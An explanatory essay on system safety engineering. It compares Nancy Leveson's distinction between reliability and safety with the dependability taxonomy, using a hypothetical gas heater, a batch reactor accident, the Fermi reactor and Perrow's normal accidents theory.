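# Reliability and safety: how reliable components combine into unsafe systems

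## What reliability, safety, failure and hazard mean

Reliability engineers try to keep machines working, while safety engineers try to keep them from doing harm. In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2011) argues that in complex machines, especially those that run on software, every part can do exactly what its designers specified while the whole does something dangerous. She therefore rejects the assumption that a machine whose parts never break will never have an accident, which has led many practitioners to treat the two closely overlapping jobs as one.

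Whether she is right depends partly on the meaning of reliability, safety, failure and hazard, words that people use loosely in everyday speech. One invented household machine is enough to define them.

A simple gas heater might have five parts. A thermostat compares the room temperature with the setting on a dial and sends a signal when the room is too cold. A valve lets gas through to the burner. An igniter makes sparks. A flame sensor, a small metal probe in the flame, sends a signal while it is hot. A control board running a short program receives both signals and operates the valve and the igniter.

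### The system and its requirements

A *system* is a set of things that act together towards some goal, and those things are its *components*. Leveson and Thomas (2018) stress in *STPA Handbook* that the goal and the boundary depend on who is describing the system. The person in the armchair sees the heater as a system for keeping warm. The gas company sees it as one component among thousands on a network, and the firm that makes the valve sees the valve as a system of coil, spring and seal. A system's environment is whatever lies outside the boundary but can still affect the system, such as the draught under the door or a visitor with a cigarette. Leveson and Thomas advise engineers to draw the boundary around the parts that the designers have some control over.

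A *requirement* states what a component or a system must do, and the requirements for a part, taken together, make up its specification. For three of the heater's parts they run like this:

- The valve opens within one second of receiving power and closes within one second of losing it.
- The flame sensor starts signalling within five seconds of the burner lighting and stops within sixty seconds of the flame going out. (Hot metal takes a while to cool.)
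- The control board, when the thermostat signals, opens the valve and runs the igniter until the sensor signals a flame. If ten seconds pass with no such signal, it closes the valve. If the sensor's signal stops later on, while the heater is running, the board closes the valve and begins the lighting sequence again.

Nothing in that list looks alarming.

### Reliability, availability and failure

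*Reliability* is the probability that an item performs its specified function for a given time under stated conditions. Leveson gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. Nobody would call the brakes unreliable, because they weren't designed to stop a car in that distance.

Engineers often express reliability as a mean time between failures. If a valve fails at a constant rate λ, its reliability over a time *t* is e^(−λt), and the mean time between failures is 1/λ. A valve that fails on average once in a hundred years therefore has a reliability of about 0.99 over one year. If the heater needs all five parts, each part has that same reliability, and the parts fail independently, the heater's reliability over the year is 0.99^5, or about 0.95, so roughly one heater in twenty breaks down within a year.

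*Availability* is the share of time for which an item is ready to do its job. An item can have high availability but low reliability. For example, a heater that cuts out once an hour and recovers in ten seconds is available more than 99.7 per cent of the time, but its chance of running for a whole day without stopping is close to zero.

A *failure* happens when a component or system stops doing what it should. Engineers disagree about whether that means meeting its specification or serving the purpose behind it. Leveson judges a component against its specification, so a part that follows a bad specification exactly has not failed. The definitions below follow her usage.

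### Accidents, hazards and safety

An *accident* is an unplanned event that causes a loss people have decided is unacceptable, and *safety* is freedom from accidents. The people with something at stake must first decide which losses are unacceptable. For the heater, everyone would list deaths, burns and a destroyed house. A landlord might add burst pipes in January, which would make a heater's failure to light a safety matter too. Leveson includes losses of money, equipment and the mission itself, so she counts a robotic spacecraft's crash as an accident even if nobody is near it. The choice of which losses to include affects every later count of accidents.

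A *hazard* is a system state that, together with certain surrounding conditions, leads to an accident. Unburnt gas collecting in a room is a hazard, but it hurts nobody until there is a spark, and on most days there may be none. Engineers separate the hazard from the accident because they can do something about the gas and very little about a visitor's cigarette. Leveson and Thomas warn beginners against listing "valve stuck open" as a hazard. A stuck valve is one possible cause of the hazard, and an analyst who starts from broken parts will tend to find only the causes that involve broken parts.

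A *safety constraint* restates a hazard as a limit on the system's behaviour that keeps it out of that hazard. The heater's constraint might be that gas must never flow unlit for more than ten seconds. The limit cannot be zero because a burner needs some gas to light. A requirement such as "keep the room at twenty degrees" states the heater's purpose, while the constraint limits how the heater may achieve it. A heater that is never installed therefore satisfies the constraint without meeting the requirement. Leveson similarly notes that the surest protection against a nuclear bomb going off by accident is not to build the bomb.

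### Two ways for the heater to explode

In a *component-failure accident*, one or more components do not meet their specifications. For example, a grain of dirt might lodge in the valve. When the room reaches its set temperature, the board cuts the power, but the valve stays open and the burner keeps running. A draught then blows the flame out, the sensor cools and its signal stops. The board commands the valve to close, but the valve again stays open. Gas fills the room and ignites when somebody flicks a light switch.

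Reliability engineers can reduce the risk of a valve sticking open by fitting a better valve or putting a second one in line with the first. If each valve has a one-in-a-hundred chance of sticking open during a year, and the valves fail independently, the chance that both stick open that year is one in ten thousand.

In a *component-interaction accident*, every component meets its specification but the combination is unsafe. The same heater can have one even when all its parts are clean and working properly. The room warms up, so the board closes the valve and the flame goes out. Fifteen seconds later, someone turns up the dial, the thermostat signals, and the board opens the valve. The board's program runs the igniter only until the sensor signals a flame. The sensor is already signalling because its probe is still hot from the previous fire, so the igniter doesn't spark. Unlit gas flows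 for forty-five seconds, until the probe cools and the signal stops. The board then follows its program for a flame that has gone out. It closes the valve, reopens it and starts sparking, which ignites forty-five seconds' worth of gas all at once.

Every part would pass if an inspector tested it afterwards. The sensor was allowed sixty seconds to stop signalling and took sixty seconds. The board followed its program, and the program matched its specification. The designers wrote the ten-second rule to enforce the safety constraint, but the rule works only if the sensor signals only while a flame is burning, and the sensor can keep signalling for up to a minute after each shutdown. Requiring the board to wait for the sensor to stop signalling before opening the valve would have prevented the explosion. Adding a second valve would not have, because it would have opened along with the first.

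### STAMP and STPA

Leveson explains accidents with a model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a matter of control. A *controller* acts on a process and receives feedback about it. Leveson writes that to do this well, a controller needs a goal, a means of acting, a means of observing, and a model of the process, meaning an internal record of the process's state and how it changes. A thermostat is about the simplest controller, and its model holds little more than the current temperature and the setting. Accidents happen when the controls in a system do not enforce a safety constraint, and component-interaction accidents usually involve a controller whose model no longer matches the process. The model in the heater's control board records only whether there is a flame, and for forty-five seconds that record was wrong.

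The dirty valve fits STAMP as well. The board issued the right command and the valve did not carry it out, so an investigator using STAMP would go on to ask why no filter, inspection or backup dealt with the dirt. Besides electronics, control in this sense includes maintenance schedules, factory procedures, managers, and regulators who write rules and read incident reports. Each is a controller with its own feedback and its own picture of the heater, which may be outdated. Leveson and Thomas say that the model leaves out no causes of accidents. That is convenient for an investigator, but since nearly any accident can be made to fit STAMP, a good fit is weak evidence for the model.

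STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is a hazard analysis method based on this model that engineers can apply before anything has gone wrong. The analyst lists the losses and hazards, draws the system as a set of control loops, and then asks of each control action whether it could be dangerous for the controller to omit it, give it, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, the analyst works out how each dangerous case could arise. For the heater, the analyst would soon identify the case where the board opens the valve and provides no spark. Looking for reasons why the board might register a flame that isn't there would then lead to the hot probe. Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found every scenario that older methods found, plus others, often involving software and no failure of any component. They developed and teach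 the method, so a reader may want independent confirmation. Even if they are right, finding more possible scenarios doesn't show how many of them have happened.

### Two claims that need counting

Leveson makes two factual claims that people often run together.

In her 2011 book, Leveson writes that component-interaction accidents, which happen without any component failure, are becoming more common as designs grow more complex. The editors of *Control*, a trade magazine, quote her as saying, "Increasingly, accidents are occurring even though nothing failed." *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) makes the milder claim that the established tools of safety analysis rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete. A single well-documented accident with no broken part is enough to show that these assumptions are incomplete, but not that such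 accidents are becoming more common.

The other claim is that accidents involving software come mostly from flawed requirements, and only seldom from programmers' mistakes in implementing them. The strength of the claim varies between sources. Leveson's lecture notes, *Software System Safety* (2004), attribute "most" software-related accidents to flawed requirements, and add departures from the assumed operating conditions as a further source. Her slides, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, use "usually", while the book attributes "nearly all" serious software-related accidents over the previous twenty years to flawed requirements. A finding of sixty per cent would be consistent with "most" but not with "nearly all".

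A single accident can also support one of the two claims but not the other. Leveson mentions an F-18 fighter that was lost after a mechanical failure made data reach the software faster than its designers had expected, which overwhelmed it. She counts this among the accidents caused by flawed requirements, but because of the mechanical failure, it is not an example of an accident without component failure.

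The examples in later sections can show that accidents happen both with and without component failures, but showing a trend would require accidents from at least two periods, sorted by the same rule. Suppose gas heaters caused 20 explosions in one decade, two of them with every part working, and 80 in the next, eight of them with every part working. Explosions without a failure would have quadrupled, but their share would still be one in ten. If a report called them "more common" because their number had grown, readers could easily think their share had grown too. The way investigators classify accidents can also change. An investigator who found no broken part in 1965 might have written "operator error" and closed the file, in which case some of the apparent rise would come from better records.

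Estimating the proportion of software-related accidents caused by flawed requirements takes a list of accidents that were not chosen for being instructive. Ten striking cases of bad requirements could be ten out of twelve accidents or ten out of a thousand. Someone then has to classify the accidents on the list, which takes judgment. The heater's program did what its specification prescribed, so its explosion counts as a requirements flaw. If the specification had said "spark until the burner is alight", and the programmer had taken a signal from the sensor as proof of that, the same code would have caused the same explosion, but two careful people could disagree about whether the flaw was in the requirements or the programming.

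## The argument that reliable parts do not make a safe system

In the second chapter of her book, Leveson challenges the assumption that a machine is safe if nothing in it fails. She argues, without relying on accident statistics, that a system can be reliable but unsafe, or safe but unreliable, and that improving one property can worsen the other.

Leveson argues that a system can be unsafe even when its parts are reliable, and even when the system as a whole is reliable. Her leading example of the first case is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which crashed after its software mistook an expected signal from the unfolding legs for a touchdown. Her example of the second is a chemical plant that reliably makes its product while releasing toxic material into the surroundings.

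Someone could object that the owners should have written "release nothing toxic" into the plant's specification. The plant would then be unreliable as well as unsafe, and the distinction between reliability and safety would disappear. Leveson keeps the distinction by treating the limit on releases as a safety constraint, not a requirement. An engineer could treat safety constraints as requirements, but would then have to know every constraint before calculating the plant's reliability, and the constraints that cause trouble are the ones nobody thought of.

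A safe but unreliable machine is easy to build. If the valve in a gas heater shuts at the slightest dip in the power supply, the heater will cut out several times a week, but no one will be hurt. Leveson also points out that an operator who ignores the written procedure is unreliable by definition, yet may prevent an accident when the procedure doesn't suit the circumstances. At Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where part of a reactor core melted in 1979, the operators followed their training, and she blames the accident partly on that. She adds that managers praise operators for breaking the rules when the results are good and punish them when the results are bad.

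Her example of a direct conflict between reliability and safety is a pressure tank. A stronger tank bursts less often, so it is more reliable, but when it bursts, the pressure inside is higher and the damage may be worse. Safety constraints can also conflict with one another. The doors of an automatic train must stay shut unless the train is stopped at a platform, but they must open anywhere if passengers have to escape.

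### The batch reactor

Leveson's most detailed example for this argument is an accident at a chemical works in England. It involved a batch reactor, which makes a chemical one load at a time. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst, which drives the reaction, and the flow of cooling water to a condenser, which carried off the heat. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm.

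One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and froze the controls. The catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow stayed low while the reaction heated up. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

Leveson (2004), in *A new accident model for engineering safer systems*, takes the story from Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer who collected such cases. She stresses that no component failed and that more reliable components would not have prevented the loss. Kletz's own account, in *Black Boxes and Accident Investigations*, a 1981 issue of his safety newsletter available from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, adds that when the alarm sounded, the operators went to find out why the gearbox was short of oil. It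 turned out to have enough, so the signal was false, but by then the reactor had overheated.

A sensor that reports low oil in a full gearbox has apparently broken its specification. The specification might have tolerated an occasional false alarm, but Kletz does not mention this. Contrary to what Leveson writes, a working sensor would have prevented the release that day. It would not have removed the design flaw, because a real shortage of oil at the same moment would have frozen the cooling water flow in the same way. The reactor is therefore a doubtful example of an accident without any failure, and a much better example of a design that let a trivial gearbox fault disable a reactor's cooling.

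The flaw was also hard to find by trial. If the dangerous stage lasted ten minutes in a ten-hour batch, only one alarm in sixty would fall within it, and the plant could have dozens of alarms without an accident while the staff grew confident in the rule.

Kletz reports that a team had carried out a hazard and operability study, in which engineers go through a plant asking what would happen if a flow, temperature or pressure departed from its intended value. The team had treated the computer as a "black box" and had not asked what it would do in each case. Kletz recommended asking this, and choosing a response for each fault at each stage of operation instead of applying one rule to all of them. He suspected that such "faults of analysis" were more dangerous than faulty equipment or programs. But the same newsletter also describes an equipment fault, in which a microprocessor should have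 switched off its outputs after a long power cut but instead opened all the valves and restarted all the pumps.

### Safety as an emergent property

Leveson calls safety an *emergent* property, meaning that it arises from how parts interact and no part has it alone. Her simplest example is fire, which needs an ignition source, fuel and oxygen together. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench, because its specification states what it should do, but cannot tell from the bench whether the valve is safe. A valve that springs shut when the power fails is a good choice for a burner's gas supply but dangerous in a reactor's cooling water line.

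Engineers usually analyze a complicated machine by studying its parts separately and adding up the results. Leveson's lecture slides, *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security*, set out when that works. The parts must operate independently and behave the same alone as they do in the whole. There must be no feedback loops among them, and examining their interactions two at a time must be enough. Even the gas heater breaks the rule about feedback, because the flame sensor's signal determines whether the board makes a spark, and the spark determines whether there is a flame to sense.

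The blog Surfing Complexity quotes an unpublished paper in which Leveson maintains that engineers can usually predict the emergent behaviour of a system they have designed. The same post contrasts her with researchers in resilience engineering, who hold that every design is incomplete and that the people running the system must keep adapting to fill the gaps. Leveson thinks that depending on such adaptation is itself dangerous.

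Her confidence seems to conflict with her claim that modern systems have too many interactions for anyone to foresee, but the two are consistent if engineers can foresee a hazard without foreseeing every way it could arise. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of a ship, which can carry lifeboats even though nobody has listed all the ways it might sink. For the batch reactor, a temperature limit that no other rule could override would have served the same purpose, whatever set off the alarm.

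### Why Leveson expects more interaction accidents

Leveson predicts that these accidents will become more common, mainly because of how software changes design. Mechanical parts limit how complicated a machine can be, because each extra function takes up space and has to work physically. Software has no such limit, which she calls the "curse of flexibility". People can easily write a program without anyone understanding how it will behave under all conditions.

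Software also doesn't wear out. When it contributes to an accident, it has usually done what its programmers intended, so she considers a box labelled "Software Fails" useless in a fault tree (a diagram of the failures that could combine to cause an accident). Adding a second copy is the standard protection against a part wearing out, but it doesn't help when an instruction is wrong, because both copies will follow it. Writing a different second version creates other problems.

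Leveson's slides describe an incident caused by a software function that nobody involved knew about. A Navy pilot ferrying missiles aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile as a planned test. The software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live one. Leveson gives no date or source for the story, which limits its value as evidence, but the mechanism is clear.

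Complexity makes such functions harder to find by testing. Five parts that can each be in two states have 32 combined states, which a tester could try in an afternoon, but thirty such parts have over a billion. Most of those states are harmless, and many can never occur, but someone has to work out which ones.

Tight coupling then takes away the time to recover. Parts are tightly coupled when a change in one quickly affects many others. The operators at the batch reactor reasonably went to check the gearbox, and a plant with a large reserve of cooling might have given them time to finish. Leveson adds that commercial pressure leaves less time to learn how a design behaves. She writes that a basic discovery took about thirty years to become a product early in the twentieth century and now takes two or three.

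These are good reasons to expect more interaction accidents if nothing else changes. Her own historical parallel, with high-pressure steam engines, is less gloomy. Their boilers often exploded in the first half of the nineteenth century because engineers didn't understand what happened inside them, and accident rates fell rapidly once they did. Software can also enforce constraints that would be awkward to enforce mechanically, such as a rule that a heater must wait for its sensor to cool, so more software doesn't necessarily mean more danger.

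### How much better parts can achieve

A short calculation shows when Leveson's argument matters in practice. Let F mean that, during one run of a machine, at least one part breaks its specification. Every run either includes such a failure or doesn't, so the chance of an accident is the sum of two pieces:

P(accident) = P(F) · P(accident | F) + (1 − P(F)) · P(accident | no F)

P(accident | F) is the probability of an accident given that some part has failed. Better parts reduce P(F), the probability of such a failure. If P(F) fell to zero, the term P(accident | F)P(F) would vanish and the risk would equal P(accident | no F). Even perfect parts cannot reduce this remaining risk, because it comes from accidents in which no part fails.

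Suppose that the probability of a part failing, P(F), is 0.001, P(accident | F) is 0.1 and P(accident | no F) is 0.0001. In a million runs, a part fails in 1,000, and 100 of those end in an accident. The other 999,000 runs produce about 100 more, for a total of about 200. If the manufacturer makes failures a hundred times rarer, a part fails in only 10 runs, and one of those ends in an accident. The remaining runs still produce about 100 accidents, so the total falls from about 200 to about 101, and the risk is only about halved.

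If P(accident | no F) is instead one in a million, the original machine has about 100 accidents that follow a failure and one that doesn't. Making failures a hundred times rarer leaves about one of each. The risk falls about fiftyfold, so the better parts were worth the money.

These numbers are invented, and the formula doesn't show which case is typical. An engineer would have to find out what share of accidents happen without a failed part. If investigators found no failed part in a fifth of the accidents involving some type of machine, perfect parts could prevent at most four fifths of them.

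The calculation also assumes that more reliable parts do not change the other two probabilities. Leveson's pressure tank is an exception, since strengthening it can make a burst more harmful. Accidents that follow a failure can also be prevented without making parts more reliable. If the sensor at the batch reactor did fail, the release counts toward the first term of the formula. Fewer false signals would have made the release less likely, but a better rule for the computer would have lowered P(accident | F) and would also have worked when the oil really was low.

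### Perrow's normal accidents and the Fermi reactor

The sociologist Charles Perrow had developed a related and more pessimistic theory after Three Mile Island. As Dulac and colleagues summarise it, accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems that are both tightly coupled and interactively complex. Perrow calls a system interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Separate failures then combine unexpectedly, and their effects spread before anyone can step in. He concluded that people should not build such systems where an accident would be catastrophic.

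Unlikely combinations of failures are hard to avoid partly because a large system contains so many possible combinations. If two parts each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a year, independently, the chance that both fail that year is one in a million. But a plant with a thousand such parts contains 499,500 pairs, so on average about one pair will fail in the same year every two years. Nearly all of those pairs will be harmless. Perrow worries about the few harmful ones that nobody has thought to look for.

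Perrow called these events "system accidents". Leveson's 2004 paper uses his term for accidents that arise from interactions and not from the failure of individual components. This blurs a difference, because Perrow concentrated on accidents that begin with failures, as Dulac and colleagues point out in a footnote. His accidents belong in the first piece of the formula, and they help to explain why P(accident | F) can be high in a complex plant. Fewer failures would lead to fewer of these accidents, so Perrow's examples are not evidence that accidents happen when every part works.

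Perrow doubts that engineers can remove the danger, because the safety devices they add make the system more complicated. One of his examples is the Enrico Fermi reactor in Michigan, which used liquid sodium as its coolant. The sodium entered below the core, and a steel cone guided it upwards. Late in construction, the builders covered the cone with zirconium plates, which had a higher melting point than the steel. Lochbaum (2013), in *Meltdown Proof*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, explains that the plates were meant to help spread out the molten material so that it could cool if the coolant stopped and the core melted.

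Six plates were fastened with screws, according to Costello (1969) in *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*, an engineering report from the repair, and two of them came loose. On 5 October 1966, as the operators were raising the reactor's power, two fuel assemblies overheated and partly melted. Lochbaum reports that later calculations and experiments put the blockage at about 97 per cent of the coolant flow through them. Workers retrieved one bent plate in 1968 and found the second only after draining the sodium. Costello thought the second was more likely to have caused the blockage because it had a broad flat surface.

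There had been warnings in June, when the sodium leaving some assemblies was 20 to 25 per cent hotter than expected, and in August, when it was 40 to 47 per cent hotter than the rest. The staff shut the reactor down and rearranged the assemblies to even out the temperatures, but did not find the cause. Engineers later concluded that the event the plates were installed for, a complete loss of coolant flow, could not happen. Dulac and colleagues write that the accident disabled the reactor permanently, but Lochbaum says that it ran again several years later.

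The Fermi accident supports Perrow's point about safety devices very well but his wider theory less well, because loose plates and a misread symptom were enough to cause it, without a chain of independent failures. It is also not an example of Leveson's component-interaction accident, since a plate that comes off its screws has failed. Stronger fastenings would have prevented the accident, as would leaving out the plates, which would have cost less.

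This is close to the answer that Dulac and colleagues give Perrow. They agree that redundancy adds complexity but object that he treats it as the only way to make a system safer. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, or shape connectors so that nobody can join the wrong wires. They can loosen the coupling too. For example, air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors with strict rules for handing over aircraft, and keep planes far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake.

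Other researchers had cited air traffic control as proof that complex, tightly coupled systems can have very few accidents. Dulac and colleagues reply that it is neither complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. The features they cite are real, but if people decide how tightly coupled a system is only after seeing its safety record, no record could count against Perrow's theory.

### How common the accidents are

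Despite the doubt about the batch reactor, the assumption Leveson criticizes is still wrong, since a gas heater could explode with every part working. Her claim that such accidents are becoming more common needs counts, but in the chapter she supports it only with the reasons about software and complexity. In her 2026 paper, Leveson again writes that interactions among parts working as designed are "increasing in number and importance", while accepting that many losses still come from component failures. In that passage she cites her own books.

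The formula suggests that interaction accidents could also seem to be increasing because component failures have become rarer. In the first worked example, half of the accidents happened without a failure. After the hundredfold improvement in parts, 100 out of 101 did, although the number of interaction accidents had not risen. An industry that spends decades improving its components should expect investigators to find broken ones in a smaller share of accidents, even if its designs are no worse.

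*Computers in Chemical Plant*, a paper by Jones from the early 1990s, describes how the Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace safety regulator, sorted reports of accidents and incidents by cause. The reports came from chemical plants and other industries that had introduced computer control. Poor "safety integrity", which includes missing back-ups and safety devices, accounted for over 30 per cent, and poor maintenance for over 15 per cent. Poor specification of what the system should do, poor design and implementation, and poor control of modifications each accounted for over 10 per cent, and the remaining causes were smaller.

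Those categories record which stage of the work went wrong, but not whether a part failed. An incorrectly reassembled machine probably had a part that didn't meet its specification, but an unrecognised hazard may have involved no failure at all. The largest category is the most ambiguous, because a missing back-up often matters only after something else has broken. The figures also come from a single period, so they cannot show a trend. They do suggest that bad maintenance and missing safeguards deserved at least as much of the regulator's attention as machines that worked as designed.

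## Safety as one attribute of dependability: the rival vocabulary

The share of accidents that happen without a failure depends on what counts as a failure. Leveson compares each part with its specification, so in her terms nothing failed in the gas heater that exploded because its flame sensor was still hot. Many computer scientists would say that the heater failed, since it was meant to heat a room without exploding, and that its specification contained a fault.

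The vocabulary of dependability began with a committee that two professional groups for fault-tolerant computing formed in 1980. The mature version appears in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which defines *dependability* as the ability to deliver a service that people can justifiably trust, and treats reliability, availability and safety as attributes of it. The founders wanted a word without the narrow technical meanings that "reliability" had picked up, as the computer scientist John Rushby explains in *Critical System Properties* (1993).

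*Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* (Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, 2001) traces the field back to 1834, when Dionysius Lardner, writing about Charles Babbage's calculating engine, recommended doing the same calculation several times independently, preferably by different methods, to catch errors. The first electronic computers, more than a century later, had very unreliable parts, so to make the whole machine reliable, designers had two or three units do the same work and compared the results. Leveson's concern is that a machine can be dangerous even when its parts are reliable.

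### From fault to failure

In the taxonomy, a system's *function* is what people intend it to do, and its specification is only a description of that function. A *failure* is the event in which the system stops fulfilling its function. An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the judged or supposed cause of an error.

Suppose the heater's programmer types 100 seconds instead of 10 as the time the control board may wait for a flame. The typing mistake is a fault. It lies *dormant* until the board runs that line of the program, when it becomes *active* and puts the wrong limit into the board's memory. The wrong limit in memory is an error. Usually the burner lights within two seconds and the error does no harm. If a draught keeps the burner from lighting, the valve stays open past the tenth second, and the board has failed.

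For the heater as a whole, the board's failure is a new fault. It causes a new error, an open valve over an unlit burner, and the heater fails when gas escapes into the room. The chain can also be traced backwards, since the programmer's slip had a cause, perhaps a late night, with its own cause. Avižienis and colleagues wrote in 2001 that fault is "a concept that serves to stop recursion". People stop at the cause that is useful to them, so a repair shop might name the board as the fault while the developer names the line of code.

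The same report gives the example of a specification writer who mistakenly leaves out something the system should do, which puts a fault in the specification. The builders follow the specification, so the finished system lacks that function and fails the first time somebody needs it. Avižienis and colleagues add in the 2004 paper that a chain can run through the interaction of components, or through the way designers put them together. Their account therefore covers accidents in which no part broke.

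### Safety as reliability against catastrophes

The 2004 paper defines availability as readiness for correct service, reliability as continuity of correct service, and safety as the "absence of catastrophic consequences on the user(s) and the environment". It does not explain how safety relates to reliability, but Avižienis and colleagues do in the 2001 report. They treat correct service and all non-catastrophic failures as a single safe state. Safety then measures how long the system stays in that state, just as reliability measures how long it continues to deliver correct service. They conclude that "safety is thus reliability with respect to catastrophic failures".

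For example, suppose a heater fails at random about once a year, somebody repairs it at once, and one failure in a thousand is catastrophic. Its reliability, the probability that it runs for a year without failing, is e^(−1), or about 0.37. Its safety, the probability that it goes the same year without a catastrophic failure, is e^(−0.001), or about 0.999.

Safety in this sense can never be lower than reliability, because a year without any failure is also a year without a catastrophic one. That seems to contradict Leveson's claim that a system can be reliable but unsafe. Her example was a chemical plant that reliably makes its product while releasing toxic material. Under the taxonomy, each harmful release is a failure, so the plant isn't reliable, and the disagreement is only about what "reliable" means.

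Even under the taxonomy, reliability that is good enough for most purposes may be far too low for safety. If a heater has a reliability of 0.999 over a year and every failure is an explosion, one house in a thousand blows up each year. In a shorter workshop version of the 2001 report, Avižienis and colleagues write that reliability and availability are closer to each other than either is to safety, because both concern interruptions of service in general, while safety concerns only one class of failures. They also accept that availability and safety can conflict. Their position is much closer to Leveson's than their one-line definition suggests.

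Avižienis and colleagues call a failure catastrophic when its harm vastly outweighs the benefit of normal service. Rushby reports the objection that safety usually concerns only how severe the harm is, since a death is no less serious when the machine that caused it was very useful. He thinks the taxonomy can meet this objection by adopting a standard definition of safety, such as the avoidance of unplanned events that cause death, injury or damage.

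The safe state also includes conditions that a safety engineer would want to exclude. The 2001 report specifies that "safe" here means free from catastrophic damage, "not from danger". A room full of unburnt gas therefore counts as safe until the gas ignites. Leveson would call it a hazard, and she wants engineers to prevent it even if nothing is there to ignite it. The nearest term in the taxonomy is "error", since an open valve over an unlit burner is a state that may lead to a failure. But errors include any wrong value in a computer's memory, so the term doesn't distinguish dangerous states from others.

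### Did the computer fail?

Leveson and the taxonomists start from almost the same phrase but treat requirements differently. Leveson defines a failure as a component's inability to perform its "intended function", which she defines by the component's requirements. Avižienis and colleagues treat those requirements as a description that can be wrong. If a system does exactly what its specification prescribes and its users find the result unacceptable, the system has failed, and the failure has uncovered a *specification fault*. The writers of the specification may have left something out, or they may have introduced an error such as a misinterpretation, an unwarranted assumption, an inconsistency or a typing mistake.

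The batch reactor's computer held the cooling water flow constant because of a false low-oil alarm. The alarm was a failure under the taxonomy, which counts false alarms as failures, and probably by Leveson's standard too, but the two disagree about whether the computer failed.

| | Dependability taxonomy | Leveson's vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Did the computer fail? | Yes. It was there to run the reactor properly, and it stopped doing so. | No. It did what its specification prescribed. |
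| What was wrong? | The specification had a fault: it made no exception for a reaction that was heating up. The fault lay dormant until an alarm came at the wrong moment. | Nobody had imposed the constraint that cooling must keep up with the reaction, and the computer's model of the plant did not cover this. |
| How did the release come about? | The low water setting was an error. It led to the computer's failure, and that led to the plant's. | The computer, the valves and the reaction interacted unsafely. |
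| What was the release? | A failure of the plant, and a catastrophic one if the harm far outweighed the benefit of normal production. | An accident, if the people with a stake in the plant regard the loss as unacceptable. |

Someone could fill in the taxonomy's column differently. Perhaps the computer's function was only to hold everything still when a fault occurred. In that case it performed its function, and the fault lay in how the engineers had designed the plant around it. The definitions don't settle this, because the only written statement of the function was in the specification, which turned out to be wrong.

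Avižienis and colleagues admit that people sometimes recognise a failure only afterwards, from its consequences, so failures can be "subjective and disputable" and may take judgment to identify. Leveson's standard is easier to check. An inspector can time the heater's sensor on a bench and compare the result with the sixty seconds in the specification, and two inspectors will probably agree.

Leveson's standard still requires judgment. She allows for requirements that people assumed without writing them down, and somebody has to decide what those were. In the abstract of her 2004 paper, she calls for a "less subjective" understanding of accidents, but an investigator who follows her approach must decide which losses are unacceptable and which constraint the designers should have imposed. Once the reactor had overheated, it was as easy to see that cooling was part of the computer's function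 as to see that the cooling needed a constraint.

Leveson attacks the assumption that a machine is safe if nothing in it fails. The taxonomy makes this assumption true by definition for the system as a whole, because it counts every catastrophe as a system failure. That does not help an engineer, because nobody can confirm in advance that a system will never fail in this sense without knowing everything it ought to do. A system can still be unsafe when every part does its own job, if the designers combined the parts badly.

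### What engineers do differently

The taxonomy offers engineers one account of very different troubles. A worn valve, a mistyped number, a misleading operating manual and a deliberate attack all enter the chain as faults, and Avižienis and colleagues give four ways of dealing with any of them:

- *Fault prevention* keeps faults from getting in, for example through careful design rules.
- *Fault tolerance* keeps faults from causing failures, often through spare or duplicate parts.
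- *Fault removal* finds and corrects faults by checking, testing and repair.
- *Fault forecasting* estimates how many faults remain and what they are likely to do.

This makes gaps easier to notice. For instance, a firm that spends heavily on duplicate computers might see that it has done nothing to check its specification. The taxonomists call this check *validation*. It is the direct remedy for specification faults, which they note can come to light at any stage of development. Fault tolerance helps much less, because even separate teams who write different programs from the same faulty specification will probably build in the same mistake.

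Fault forecasting is weak here too. According to the 2004 paper, evaluating safety with respect to accidental development faults was then either unfeasible or gave results that meant little, because no accepted basis in probability theory existed. A calculation such as e^(−0.001) works for parts that fail at a known rate, but an engineer has no such rate for a mistake in a specification.

Leveson's approach begins with the harm. Rushby expects that engineers in the dependability tradition who worry about unsafe requirements will try to write better requirements, while methods that deal directly with safety might do more for that purpose. A safety engineer who wants to prevent a fire lists what a fire needs and then removes the flammable material or the source of sparks, without first having to find every mistake in the specification.

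Rushby uses an example from Leveson to show how this changes a program. The protection system of a nuclear reactor compares a series of measurements with their limits, marks any that exceed them as "tripped", and shuts the reactor down if certain combinations have tripped. The obvious program starts with every measurement untripped and then checks them one by one. If it stalls halfway, some dangerous readings may stay unmarked, and the reactor may keep running. A safer program starts with every measurement tripped and clears each one only after finding it within its limit. If that program stalls, the reactor may shut down needlessly.

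Both programs give the same answers whenever they finish, so testing their normal results wouldn't distinguish them. An engineer using the taxonomy could still prefer the safer one, because a dependability specification may include safeguards against dangerous conditions. But a programmer who asks only whether the program computes the right answer has no reason to think about the starting values.

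Rushby also describes an early trial of this method. Leveson and a colleague, Harvey, analysed a spacecraft's flight and telemetry control program, which was just over 1,250 lines long. They assumed that the software had caused a dangerous condition and worked backwards to find out how. In two days they found a sequence of events that could have destroyed the spacecraft and that an independent group had missed in conventional testing. The result is encouraging, but it concerns one program, and the people reporting it were promoting the method. It also doesn't show whether the choice of vocabulary matters, because a team that talks about faults and failures could work backwards from a disaster too.

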